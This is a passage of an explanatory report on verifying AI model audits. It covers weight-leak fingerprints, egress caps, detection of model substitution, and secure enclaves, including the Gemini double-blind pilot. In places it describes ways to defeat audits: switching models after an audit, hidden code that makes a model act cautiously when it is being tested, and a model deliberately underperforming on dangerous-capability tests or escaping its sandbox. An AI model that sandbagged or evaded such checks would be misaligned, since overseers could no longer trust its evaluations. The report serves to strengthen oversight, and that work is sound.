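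The developer can't check even a durable fingerprint without querying the leaked model, which a thief who runs it privately will never allow. A match wouldn't prove that the auditor leaked the model, because the developer also has access to every marked copy. The marks also change the weights, so each auditor's file has its own hash and none is exactly the model that the public uses. Fingerprints can't recover a leaked copy, though they may deter an auditor with a reputation to lose.

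### Caps on outgoing data

Copying a model's weights is quick only if the connection is fast. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how quickly data can leave the computers that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the reasoning behind such limits. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that by any method, and 10 gigabytes is about 1.3 per cent of a 744-gigabyte model.

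Audit results can be far smaller than this. A million words of English take up about 6 megabytes, so a cap of 6 megabytes a day would let an auditor take out a million words daily. A thief using the entire allowance would need about 340 years to extract 744 gigabytes. The cap could be tighter, because text generally compresses much better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models could send only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which would then write the full reply.

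*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, proposes a cap of this kind. It calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that the cap still works if nobody notices a theft. To stay under it, a developer could combine results, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning from them, before sending them out.

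They also state the main assumption, that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The assumption may fail if the developer has made only small changes to a public model, because a thief can download the public part and steal just the changes. It certainly fails for an auditor's questions. A set of 1,000 questions at 500 bytes each is half a megabyte, which could leave in two hours under the cap of 6 megabytes a day.

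A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop anyone from walking out with a drive, so the building needs guards and searches. Because the cap works only while the weights are inside, it suits an audit on the developer's premises but can't help with a file the auditor has already taken away.

### Quantum deletion and copy protection

Quantum physics could make perfect copying impossible, because no general method can copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem). Cryptographers have used this to design certified deletion, in which a recipient proves that it has destroyed data, and copy protection, which produces programs that people can run but not duplicate.

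Certified deletion uses qubits, the units of quantum information. A qubit can carry a 0 or a 1 in either of two ways, called upright and diagonal here. Someone who reads the qubit the way it was written gets the correct bit, but reading it the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit.

Suppose Alice wants to send the bit 0 and prepares four qubits. Positions 1 and 3 are upright and carry 1 and 0, while positions 2 and 4 are diagonal and both carry 1. The upright bits add up to an odd number, so she flips her message from 0 to 1. If the sum were even, she would leave the message unchanged. She sends Bob the qubits, the flipped message and an encrypted note of which positions are upright.

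To delete the message, Bob reads all four qubits diagonally and sends Alice the results. She checks that positions 2 and 4 both give 1. Bob has now destroyed the upright bits, so even if he gets the key to the note later, he can't tell whether Alice flipped the message. If he reads some qubits upright to try to save their bits, he risks getting a diagonal one wrong, because he doesn't know which is which. With hundreds of qubits, Alice would almost certainly catch him.

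The scheme is hard to use for an audit because Bob must not have the key before he deletes the ciphertext. Broadbent and Islam note that if he had both, he could read the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a convincing proof of deletion. The scheme can therefore show that an auditor deleted a model it never opened, but an auditor has to run the model.

Bartusek and colleagues try to let Bob use a program before he deletes it. In one protocol, he computes on an encrypted program with Alice's help and can then prove that he has deleted it. In another, he runs a scrambled program on his own, but this works only for certain kinds of program and relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a form of scrambling that is still impractical for large programs. They describe the general problem as "wide open".

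Size is another obstacle. Earlier schemes that met the usual security standard needed many qubits for each bit of data. Chung and colleagues have reduced this to little more than one qubit per bit for encryption, and four for a group of more flexible tools that includes software leasing. A 744-gigabyte model contains about 6 trillion bits, so it would still need about 6 trillion qubits for encryption, or 24 trillion for the more flexible tools. The auditor would also have to store them undisturbed until the audit ended. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) reports a laboratory demonstration of Broadbent and Islam's protocol with photons, which is good evidence for the principle, but at a far smaller scale.

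Copy protection is no closer to use on large models. Scott Aaronson introduced the quantum version in 2009, and his *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011) points out that copy protection is impossible with ordinary information. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (Behera, Cakan and Goyal, 2026) shows how to protect decryption keys, programs that recognise a single password, and some broader classes of program. But *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) states that no method can protect every program. As *Uncloneable Cryptography* (2022) explains, a pirate who can work out a program from its answers can pass on that knowledge instead of the quantum state. Nobody has shown that a large language model can be worked out exactly this way, but a good imitation may be enough for a thief.

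### Whether a leaked model loses its value

One could reply that permanent loss matters less than it seems, because AI advances quickly and a leaked model soon falls behind. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer's lead is worth $100 million today and halves in value every six months. A copy that the auditor failed to delete would then be worth about $6 million after two years. This argument is persuasive about commercial value, and it suggests that developers could give auditors plain copies of some retired models so that the auditors can develop their methods freely.

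The danger from a leaked model may last much longer. A model that can help someone make a pathogen will still be able to do so in ten years, however good newer models are. The leak matters less once anyone can download an equally capable model, but if all developers keep that ability from the public, the leaked copy remains an unusual risk.

A leaked model that can automate AI research may also help the thief keep up, because the thief could use it to build a better one. Thiergart and colleagues are particularly concerned about such models, since they could lead to rapid further improvements. A developer therefore has to judge how dangerous its model might become before handing over a plain copy, because it can't undo the decision.

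## Whether the audited model is the one in use

A developer that never hands over its weights avoids the risk of a permanent leak, but the auditor then has no copy to compare with the model the public uses. An auditor must decide which changes turn a model into a different one before it can detect substitution.

### Three senses of "the same model"

Two models are the same in the strictest sense if their files contain identical bits, which a hash can confirm. They have equal behaviour if, for every question, both give each possible answer with the same probability. One matching answer proves little, because models usually choose their words partly at random. They have common descent if a developer made one from the other, or both from the same ancestor, by further training or compression.

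| Change | Identical bits? | Equal behaviour? | Common descent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed version | No | Nearly, though the wording often differs | Yes |
| Lightly fine-tuned version | No | Often similar, but perhaps not where it matters | Yes |
| Same weights with a new system prompt or new tools | Yes, for the weights | No | Yes |

Developers often compress a model by quantization. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, report that a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8 per cent after compression. A customer might reasonably call the two versions the same model, even though their hashes differ.

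Light fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's output on others. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code. After only 42 updates to the weights, their test could detect, more than half the time, a change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. A change in wording may be harmless, but fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals.

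A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text. It can make a model more cautious or more obliging without changing the weights. Giving a model tools to search the web or run programs also lets it do things that it couldn't do alone. A hash of the weights doesn't show which system prompt or tools are in use.

Showing that the model in use descends from the audited one is not enough for an audit, since a version with its refusals removed also descends from it. Descent is also hard to judge from outputs. Gao and colleagues measured the distance between the outputs of 13 models and found that members of a family usually clustered together, but some generations of OpenAI's GPT models did not. One company's version of Llama was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

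The best standard for an audit is that the deployed system matches the audited one bit for bit in everything that shapes its answers: the weights, inference code, system prompt, tools, filters and settings. An auditor who sees only outputs can use the weaker standard of equal behaviour.

### Commitments

A developer can bind itself to all these items in advance by publishing a commitment to each. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment as the result of a calculation, Commit(m; ρ), where m is the file and ρ is a random number. The developer publishes the result and keeps m and ρ secret. To open the commitment later, it reveals both, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check the result.

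A commitment must be hiding, meaning the published value reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly open it to a different file.

A plain hash is binding but doesn't hide data that someone can guess. Suppose an auditor publishes the hash of an answer key for ten questions with four options each. There are only 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible keys, so the developer can hash them all on a laptop and see which one matches. If the auditor adds a random 256-bit number to the key before hashing it, the developer has to guess that number as well, which is infeasible.

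The same problem affects short system prompts and can affect weights. Nobody can guess a new 140-gigabyte file, but if a developer has secretly built its product on an unmodified public model, anyone can hash the public models and find the match. Including a fresh random number in the hash prevents this too.

A developer that makes a separate commitment for each item can change its system prompt and still show that the weights are the ones the auditor tested. Someone then has to decide whether the new prompt needs another audit.

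### Where a developer can switch models

In the basic sequence, the developer commits to a model, the auditor tests the committed model, and the developer or the auditor ties later outputs to the same commitment. A switch is possible at every stage:

1. **Before the commitment.** Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published auditing schemes are at least partly open to a developer who sees the test data first and prepares a model that passes but behaves quite differently on fresh data. The developer should therefore commit before it learns the questions, and the auditor should use new questions each time.
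2. **At the commitment.** The developer can commit to a cautious model that it never intends to sell. The commitment is still binding, but it binds the developer to the wrong file.
3. **During the audit.** The developer's machine can hash the committed file and then send the questions to another model. To rule this out, the auditor has to control the machine, obtain an attestation of what is running on it, or receive a zero-knowledge proof that the answers came from the committed weights.
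4. **After the audit.** The developer can compress the model to save money, change the system prompt or send some customers' questions to another model.

A commitment alone can't prevent the last kind of switch, because the public sees only answers. The auditor has to check whether those answers could have come from the committed model.

### Comparing answers with a reference

An auditor who can only send questions to a service can compare the service's answers with those from a copy of the model the auditor trusts. For an open model such as Llama, the auditor can run the published weights. For a closed model, the auditor could collect reference answers while the committed model runs under supervision during the audit, then question the public service later.

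Gao and colleagues collected 250 short texts from each source, ten for each of 25 prompts. They compared pairs of texts written for the same prompt and counted the positions at which they matched. If texts from one source match each other more than they match texts from the other, the sources probably behave differently. To see how large a gap chance can produce, they repeated the comparison many times with both samples drawn from the reference. They raised an alarm only if the gap between the two sources was larger than 95 per cent of the gaps from these repeats, which limits the false alarm rate to 5 per cent.

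The test in "Model Equality Testing", a paper co-written by Percy Liang, had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across several kinds of compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied the test, with a stricter limit on false alarms, to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failure doesn't prove dishonesty, because a faulty setting also changes the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

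Cai and colleagues had much less success with the same method. On smaller models, they rarely detected compression in more than a fifth of trials, even when every answer came from the compressed version. On a larger model, when the provider replaced only 20 per cent of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5 per cent, the same as the false alarm rate. This is partly because the gap in this test shrinks with the square of the share replaced, so replacing a fifth of the answers leaves only a twenty-fifth of the gap. Cai and colleagues also trained programs to recognise compressed models by their style, but these did no better than chance.

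The newest test costs less to run and works well on a simpler problem. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models. The researchers repeatedly asked each relay to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours, because each model favours certain choices.

Suppose the trusted service picks 7 in 40 of 50 replies, while the suspect service picks it in only 20 of 50. If both use the same model, the best estimate is that each would pick 7 in 30 replies and other numbers in 20. Pearson's chi-squared statistic squares each difference from the estimate, divides it by the estimate, and adds the results. The total is 10²/30 + 10²/30 + 10²/20 + 10²/20, or about 16.7. Chance alone would produce a total at least this large about once in 22,000 comparisons. Miao and colleagues do this for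 five questions and combine the results in a way that gives most weight to the strongest evidence.

In one study, each of 16 recent models took a turn as the advertised model, and for each one, all 16 took turns supplying the answers. With 250 requests per audit, the test was right about whether the advertised model was answering more than 99.5 per cent of the time for each of the four advertised models studied most closely. Each audit cost less than five cents. This average is a poor measure of false alarms, because only one of the 16 cases for each model was honest. The test is designed to have a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The substitutes were separately released models, which are easier to detect than compressed copies.

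The test can also flag a model whose weights haven't changed. When Miao and colleagues kept Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place but made minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, the test flagged it in up to 31 per cent of audits. After moderate changes, such as an instruction about the style of the answers, the test flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99 per cent of the time. These are false alarms unless the audit covered the system prompt as well as the weights.

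A dishonest service can also pass any fixed set of questions by recognising them and sending them to the audited model. The auditor should therefore vary the questions and send them from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts.

### Why identical models give different answers

Exact matching would be simpler than statistics, but the same weights often produce slightly different numbers on different machines. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, a chip that keeps only three digits would round 100 plus 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 would change nothing. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

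Real chips keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and even how many other customers are using the service at that moment. The resulting rounding differences usually have no visible effect. When two words have almost the same score, however, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

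Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to the same model 1,000 times, always selecting the highest-scoring word, and got 80 different answers, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts and never got an exact match.

Thinking Machines Lab has shown that special software can remove the differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt, if the chip and the program stay the same. An auditor could then rerun a prompt and require exactly the same answer. But large services use a mixture of chips and programs, so their auditors must allow for small differences.

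### Recomputing answers on a trusted copy

Karvonen and colleagues check each word of an answer against a trusted copy of the model, and they remove one source of variation, the random choice of words. Many inference programs add a random number to each possible word's logit, the score the model gives it, and pick the word with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them.

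Suppose the logits for "yes" and "no" are 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.1 and 0.9. Adding each random number to its logit gives 2.1 for "yes" and 2.4 for "no", so the model should answer "no". If the service answered "yes", the checker records a gap of 0.3. Rounding normally changes the choice only when the totals are almost tied, so frequent large gaps suggest a different model or different settings. The checker can process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

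Honest services and the trusted copy chose the same token (a word or part of a word) more than 98 per cent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues could detect models compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly after 300 tokens, with false alarms held to 1 per cent. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory of the conversation, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

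Setting the tolerance partly means deciding what counts as the same model. For one of the three models Karvonen and colleagues tested, a common alternative inference program, used honestly, produced differences about as large as those caused by compressing the working memory. They left that program out of their main comparison. If they had accepted its use as honest, they would have had to accept this kind of compression too.

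The larger obstacle is that the checker needs the weights, the seed and the exact method of choosing words. Outsiders can therefore use the method on open models, but for a closed model someone has to run the trusted copy where the developer can protect it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this in an enclave on the provider's premises. Because a large model may not fit in an enclave, the computation is divided into blocks. The provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and gives the client their hashes. The client later chooses some blocks, and the enclave recomputes only those. The same procedure covers fine-tuning, so it can also provide evidence that a model was derived from a particular earlier one.

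### Fingerprints of activations

A service can record some of the model's activations along with each answer, which gives a checker more evidence than the answer alone. The checker runs the answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations, allowing for small differences. These activation fingerprints are measurements, unlike the marks that developers plant in copies to trace a leak.

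The method in *TOPLOC* (2025) records the largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and compresses them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The paper reports that it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its experiments, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues, however, say that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization. When they set the threshold separately for each case, TOPLOC's measurements revealed 4-bit quantization after a few tokens, so the weakness seems to lie mainly in the threshold.

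An alternative method, Activation-DiFR, uses a random grid of numbers to reduce thousands of activations to a handful of values. It detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier methods.

However, a provider can write an answer with any model, then run the finished text through the committed model and record genuine activations. This costs at least as much as honest service, so it would not appeal to a company that substitutes models to save money, but a developer that wants to hide how its real model behaves may accept the expense. Checking the words against a shared seed can detect the substitution, because the committed model would probably have chosen different words.

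### How many answers to check

Checkers don't have to recompute every answer. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used a method called TOPLOC to check work from untrusted computers. Checking was up to 100 times faster than producing the answers, and checkers could save more time by checking only a random sample of batches. The computers' operators didn't know which batches would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

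Suppose 1 per cent of a service's answers come from a model other than the audited one. If an auditor checks 300 answers at random, the chance that they all come from the audited model is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that doesn't. In general, if a share f of the answers comes from another model, n checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The total number of answers hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion answers as for a million.

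The formula assumes that every check gives the right result. If the checks detect only half of the substitutes, perhaps because many answers are short, the chance of catching the developer falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If 1 honest answer in 1,000 fails the check, an honest developer has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. The auditor should therefore treat a single failure as a reason to check more answers.

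The sample must also be random, and the developer must not know which answers the auditor will choose. If the auditor draws the sample from the developer's logs, the developer has to commit to the logs first, and the auditor still needs evidence that they are complete.

Random checks are poor at finding rare substitutions. If a developer uses another model for one answer in a million, perhaps for a single customer, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. A 95 per cent chance would take about 3 million checks. A state could also run a second model on machines it has never declared, and none of that model's answers would be in the sample. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

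## Running an audit inside sealed hardware

Comparing a service's answers with a reference shows only whether they probably came from the audited model. During the audit, an enclave can provide more direct evidence, because the chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded. An enclave can also hide each side's files from the other while a program uses both. Methods of computing on encrypted data could do this without an enclave, but they are not yet practical for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

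### From the factory to the release of data

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an auditor can come to trust an enclave on someone else's machine. The process runs as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
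2. When someone starts an enclave, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next one before handing control to it. The firmware hashes the operating system, for example, and the operating system hashes the application. These hashes are the measurements.
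4. The auditor sends a fresh challenge, and the chip signs a report containing the challenge, the measurements and a temporary public key, as in the Weight Custody Manifest.
5. The auditor checks the report and compares every measurement with the value it expects. If everything matches, it encrypts its questions for this enclave and sends them. The developer makes the same checks before it sends the weights.

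The auditor needs the challenge because an old signature remains valid. Without a challenge, the machine's operator could load different software today and send the auditor a genuine report from last month.

The hardware often combines the measurements into a single value. In a toy version, this value starts at 0. For each new layer, the chip multiplies the value by 10, adds the layer's fingerprint, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. If the firmware, operating system and application have the fingerprints 12, 35 and 7, the value becomes 12, then 58 and finally 5. If someone alters the operating system so that its fingerprint is 36, the final value is 15, and the auditor notices the change. Real systems use a cryptographic hash because an attacker could easily alter the software without changing the result of this simple arithmetic.

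Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the weights and questions have to travel between the two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, that have their own enclaves. The main processor's enclave encrypts the data again before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it in its private memory and encrypts the results before returning them. The GPU also turns off debugging tools and performance counters, which could otherwise reveal its activity. The GPU produces its own attestation, so the auditor has two reports to check.

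### Which layers an auditor can check

A measurement is useful only if the auditor knows which program it stands for. A dishonest developer could publish the source code of a harmless program, load a different one and tell the auditor to expect the second program's hash. To rule this out, the auditor can build the program from the published source and check that its hash matches the measurement. With ordinary software, the hashes often differ even when everyone is honest, because the tools that turn source code into a working program may insert the date or a folder name. A reproducible build removes such differences, so everyone who starts from the same source gets an identical file.

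An auditor who lacks the skill to rebuild the software can ask someone else to do it. Trask and colleagues point out that all honest rebuilders get the same value, so one rebuilder publishing a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, which are the microcode that controls the processor's basic operations and the firmware of its security processor. So an auditor has to trust Intel when using its enclave technology, TDX, and AMD when using its equivalent, SEV-SNP. The machine can't misreport which version of these layers it has, because the key that signs the report depends on the version, and the auditor can refuse versions with known flaws. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so a cloud company can't prepare a special one for a single target. These safeguards don't protect an auditor from the chip maker itself, which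 is a more serious problem when the auditor is a state.

Outside experts sometimes examine these layers. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of TDX that Google's staff worked on with Intel in the second and third quarters of 2025. Such reviews are useful, but an ordinary auditor can't repeat them. The protection in NVIDIA's GPUs is harder to assess. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that it relies on a proprietary and highly complex system that is difficult to inspect.

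The auditor also has to read the software, because a program with the expected measurement can still be unsafe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins. An administrator could wait until the auditor had checked the report, then log in and change the code. Enclave software therefore needs to disable remote login, the keyboard and the screen, and block or tightly limit outgoing messages.

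### The Attestable Audits prototype

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system, built at the University of Cambridge, that covers both the audit and the later use of the model. The auditor first agrees the test code and questions with a regulator. The auditor and the developer then check the enclave's attestation and send their encrypted files to the enclave. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the system. The test produces one overall score, and the enclave signs a statement that ties this score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. It then publishes the statement in a public log.

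Customers later use the model in another enclave, which stops if the hash of the weights doesn't match the one in the log. With each answer, the customer receives a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and its audit score. A developer that served every customer this way could not switch models unnoticed after the audit, whereas the statistical tests can detect a switch only after many answers. However, the developer would have to run its whole service in enclaves.

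The protocol also has an optional stage for models that don't fit in the audit enclave. The developer compresses the model inside an enclave, which attests that the compressed version came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then deploy the original and treat the audit of the compressed version as a valid approximation. The attestation doesn't justify this, because it shows only that one model came from the other, and compression can change a model's behaviour. A developer could avoid the problem by deploying the compressed version instead.

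The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, the enclave technology in Amazon's AWS cloud, which had no GPU support. It used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each. The researchers sent the model 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic conversations. They also ran the model outside an enclave, on the same number of processor cores and on a GPU.

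| | Enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave reduced accuracy and speed only slightly. The compressed model scored about the same in the enclave as on an ordinary processor, so most of the difference from its score on the GPU comes from compression and other settings. Using the enclave cost about twice as much as using the ordinary processor because it required renting a larger machine.

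Nearly all the remaining cost comes from working without a GPU. A 200-token answer took about 109 seconds in the enclave and one second on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but according to the prices in their table, that figure is for an ordinary processor. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect that an enclave with a GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

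Users of the prototype have to trust Amazon, which supplies both the enclave technology and the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can rely on whichever attestation they trust. This would make the result more believable, but it would also make the files less safe, since a breach of any one enclave could leak them.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

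Llama's weights are public, so the Cambridge prototype had no real secrets to protect. Neither did an earlier trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, a program for computing on other organisations' data without seeing it. OpenMined ran the trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of confidential questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100.

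With everyone on one call, the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. People spent almost 27 minutes of this preparing and approving the computation, while moving the files, running the model and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Participants asked for a simpler sign that the result was secure, like the padlock in web browsers. The outside researcher could also see the model's architecture, which most developers of secret models would not accept.

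On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists its partners as OpenMined, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the smaller Gemini models.

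AVERI used prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. They came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. AVERI held the keys to the prompts and answers, and its staff graded the answers. Singapore's institute then tested the model with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or answers.

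The claim to be first applies only to this combination of a secret language model and a secret test. Trask and colleagues mention that an MLCommons project had already tested encrypted medical imaging models in the same Google service.

The evaluation procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and inference code, the auditor prepares the questions and test code, and the two agree to work together.
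2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side separately asks for the enclave's attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test. The auditor can then write and correct its program without touching the real weights.
5. Each side uploads its real files and its code, with sensitive parts of the code blacked out.
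6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code, together with evidence about the hidden parts, and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to one side or both, as they have agreed.

The approved code can do more than ask questions. It could also read the model's activations, for example, if the developer agreed.

### Hiding code from the other side

The evidence about hidden code in step 6 solves a problem that simpler uses of an enclave don't have. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires write a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and send in their balances. Both can read the whole program, so they know it will output only the answer.

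In an audit, the code may be as secret as the data. A developer's inference code reveals the model's architecture, and an auditor's test code reveals the auditor's methods. But if the auditor accepts code it can't read, that code might send the auditor's test questions to the developer.

The solution relies on secret code being made of ordinary parts. A neural network runs long sequences of additions, multiplications and similar operations, most of which come from public libraries such as PyTorch. The order of the operations may be a trade secret, but a single addition isn't, and it can't send anything over a network. The two sides can therefore agree on a list of harmless operations. The developer blacks out the sensitive lines, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that they use only operations on the list. A hidden line that would open a network connection fails the check. The auditor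 can hide its own methods in the same way.

This check protects secrecy but provides much less evidence of honesty. Comparisons and multiplications are enough to make a model more cautious whenever a question looks like a test, so the hidden lines could do this using only operations on the list. They could also hide part of a question in the model's answer, for instance in its choice of words, and the developer could recover it if the answers went to both sides. This risk was small in the Gemini pilot because the answers went to the evaluators.

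### What the Gemini pilot left to trust

The pilot did not fully apply the list of approved operations. Gemini uses some proprietary operations, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering work, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the code or restrict all of it to the list. Trask and colleagues disclose this and say that AVERI knew and accepted it.

Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the builds. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements for the operating system in Confidential Space, its enclave service, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so an outsider can't produce the same file to confirm that the measurement belongs to the published source.

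The pilot's most important limit is that Google had several roles. As Trask and colleagues describe it, an enclave's protection should fail only if the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer from whom the evaluators wanted to hide their questions. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so if Google had cheated, the evaluators would have been relying partly on Google to reveal it.

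Isaac and colleagues' claim that the system can "cryptographically verify" the privacy of both sides is therefore too strong for this pilot. There is no sign that Google tried to read the test questions, and the arrangement protects well against accidents, such as questions ending up in a training set through a forgotten log. The pilot is weaker evidence that an evaluator could keep the questions from a developer that deliberately tried to obtain them. Repeating the pilot in another company's cloud, with an attestation service that Google doesn't control, would test this better.

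The seven steps also don't link the weights in the enclave to the model Google offers the public, so the evaluators would still need the statistical tests to compare the two.

Trask and colleagues report an overhead of less than 5 per cent, but they took that figure from a 2023 article on NVIDIA's technical blog and did not measure the overhead in the pilot. OpenMined's report on the 2024 trial also cites a figure below 5 per cent from earlier work. The figure may well be right for one GPU, but it is far below the fivefold overhead that Schnabl and colleagues expect, so a measurement on a real audit would be valuable.

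The pilot used a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models need many such chips, and Trask and colleagues leave evaluations on GPU clusters to future work. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal something about the model's design, even if the messages are encrypted. For now, Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a greater obstacle than computing costs.

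They also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models with advanced hacking skills, because if a model tried to change its weights or escape its sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. But the measurements they describe happen when software loads, so detecting a later change would require further checks while the model is running.

### Genuine results from poor tests

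An attestation can show that the agreed program ran on the agreed files, but not that the program was a good test. In the Cambridge prototype, the model got 51.4 per cent of the general knowledge questions right, but the score rose to 57.4 per cent if the researchers left out replies that their program couldn't interpret. An enclave could produce an equally valid signature for either score.

The developer can also choose which genuine results people see. Trask and colleagues cite research on a frontier laboratory that tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published only the best score. If all 27 tests had run in enclaves, every score would have been authentic, but the published one would have been just as misleading. An enclave also cannot stop a model from deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

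Readers can't judge whether secret questions are relevant or hard enough, so someone other than the developer has to review them. In the Cambridge protocol, the regulator agrees to the questions in advance. For AILuminate, MLCommons' working groups, which included people from AVERI, defined the hazards and the rules for what counts as a violation. Keeping the questions secret lets the auditor reuse them, because the developer hasn't had a chance to train on them.

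### Attacks that need physical access

Researchers have broken important guarantees of these chips several times since 2025. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek reports that the attack can extract cryptographic keys from both companies' enclaves, including the keys that sign attestations. With the signing keys, an attacker can run AI programs outside NVIDIA's protection while making them appear to be inside it.

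The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to an account Schneier reproduces in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD responded similarly, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no mitigations.

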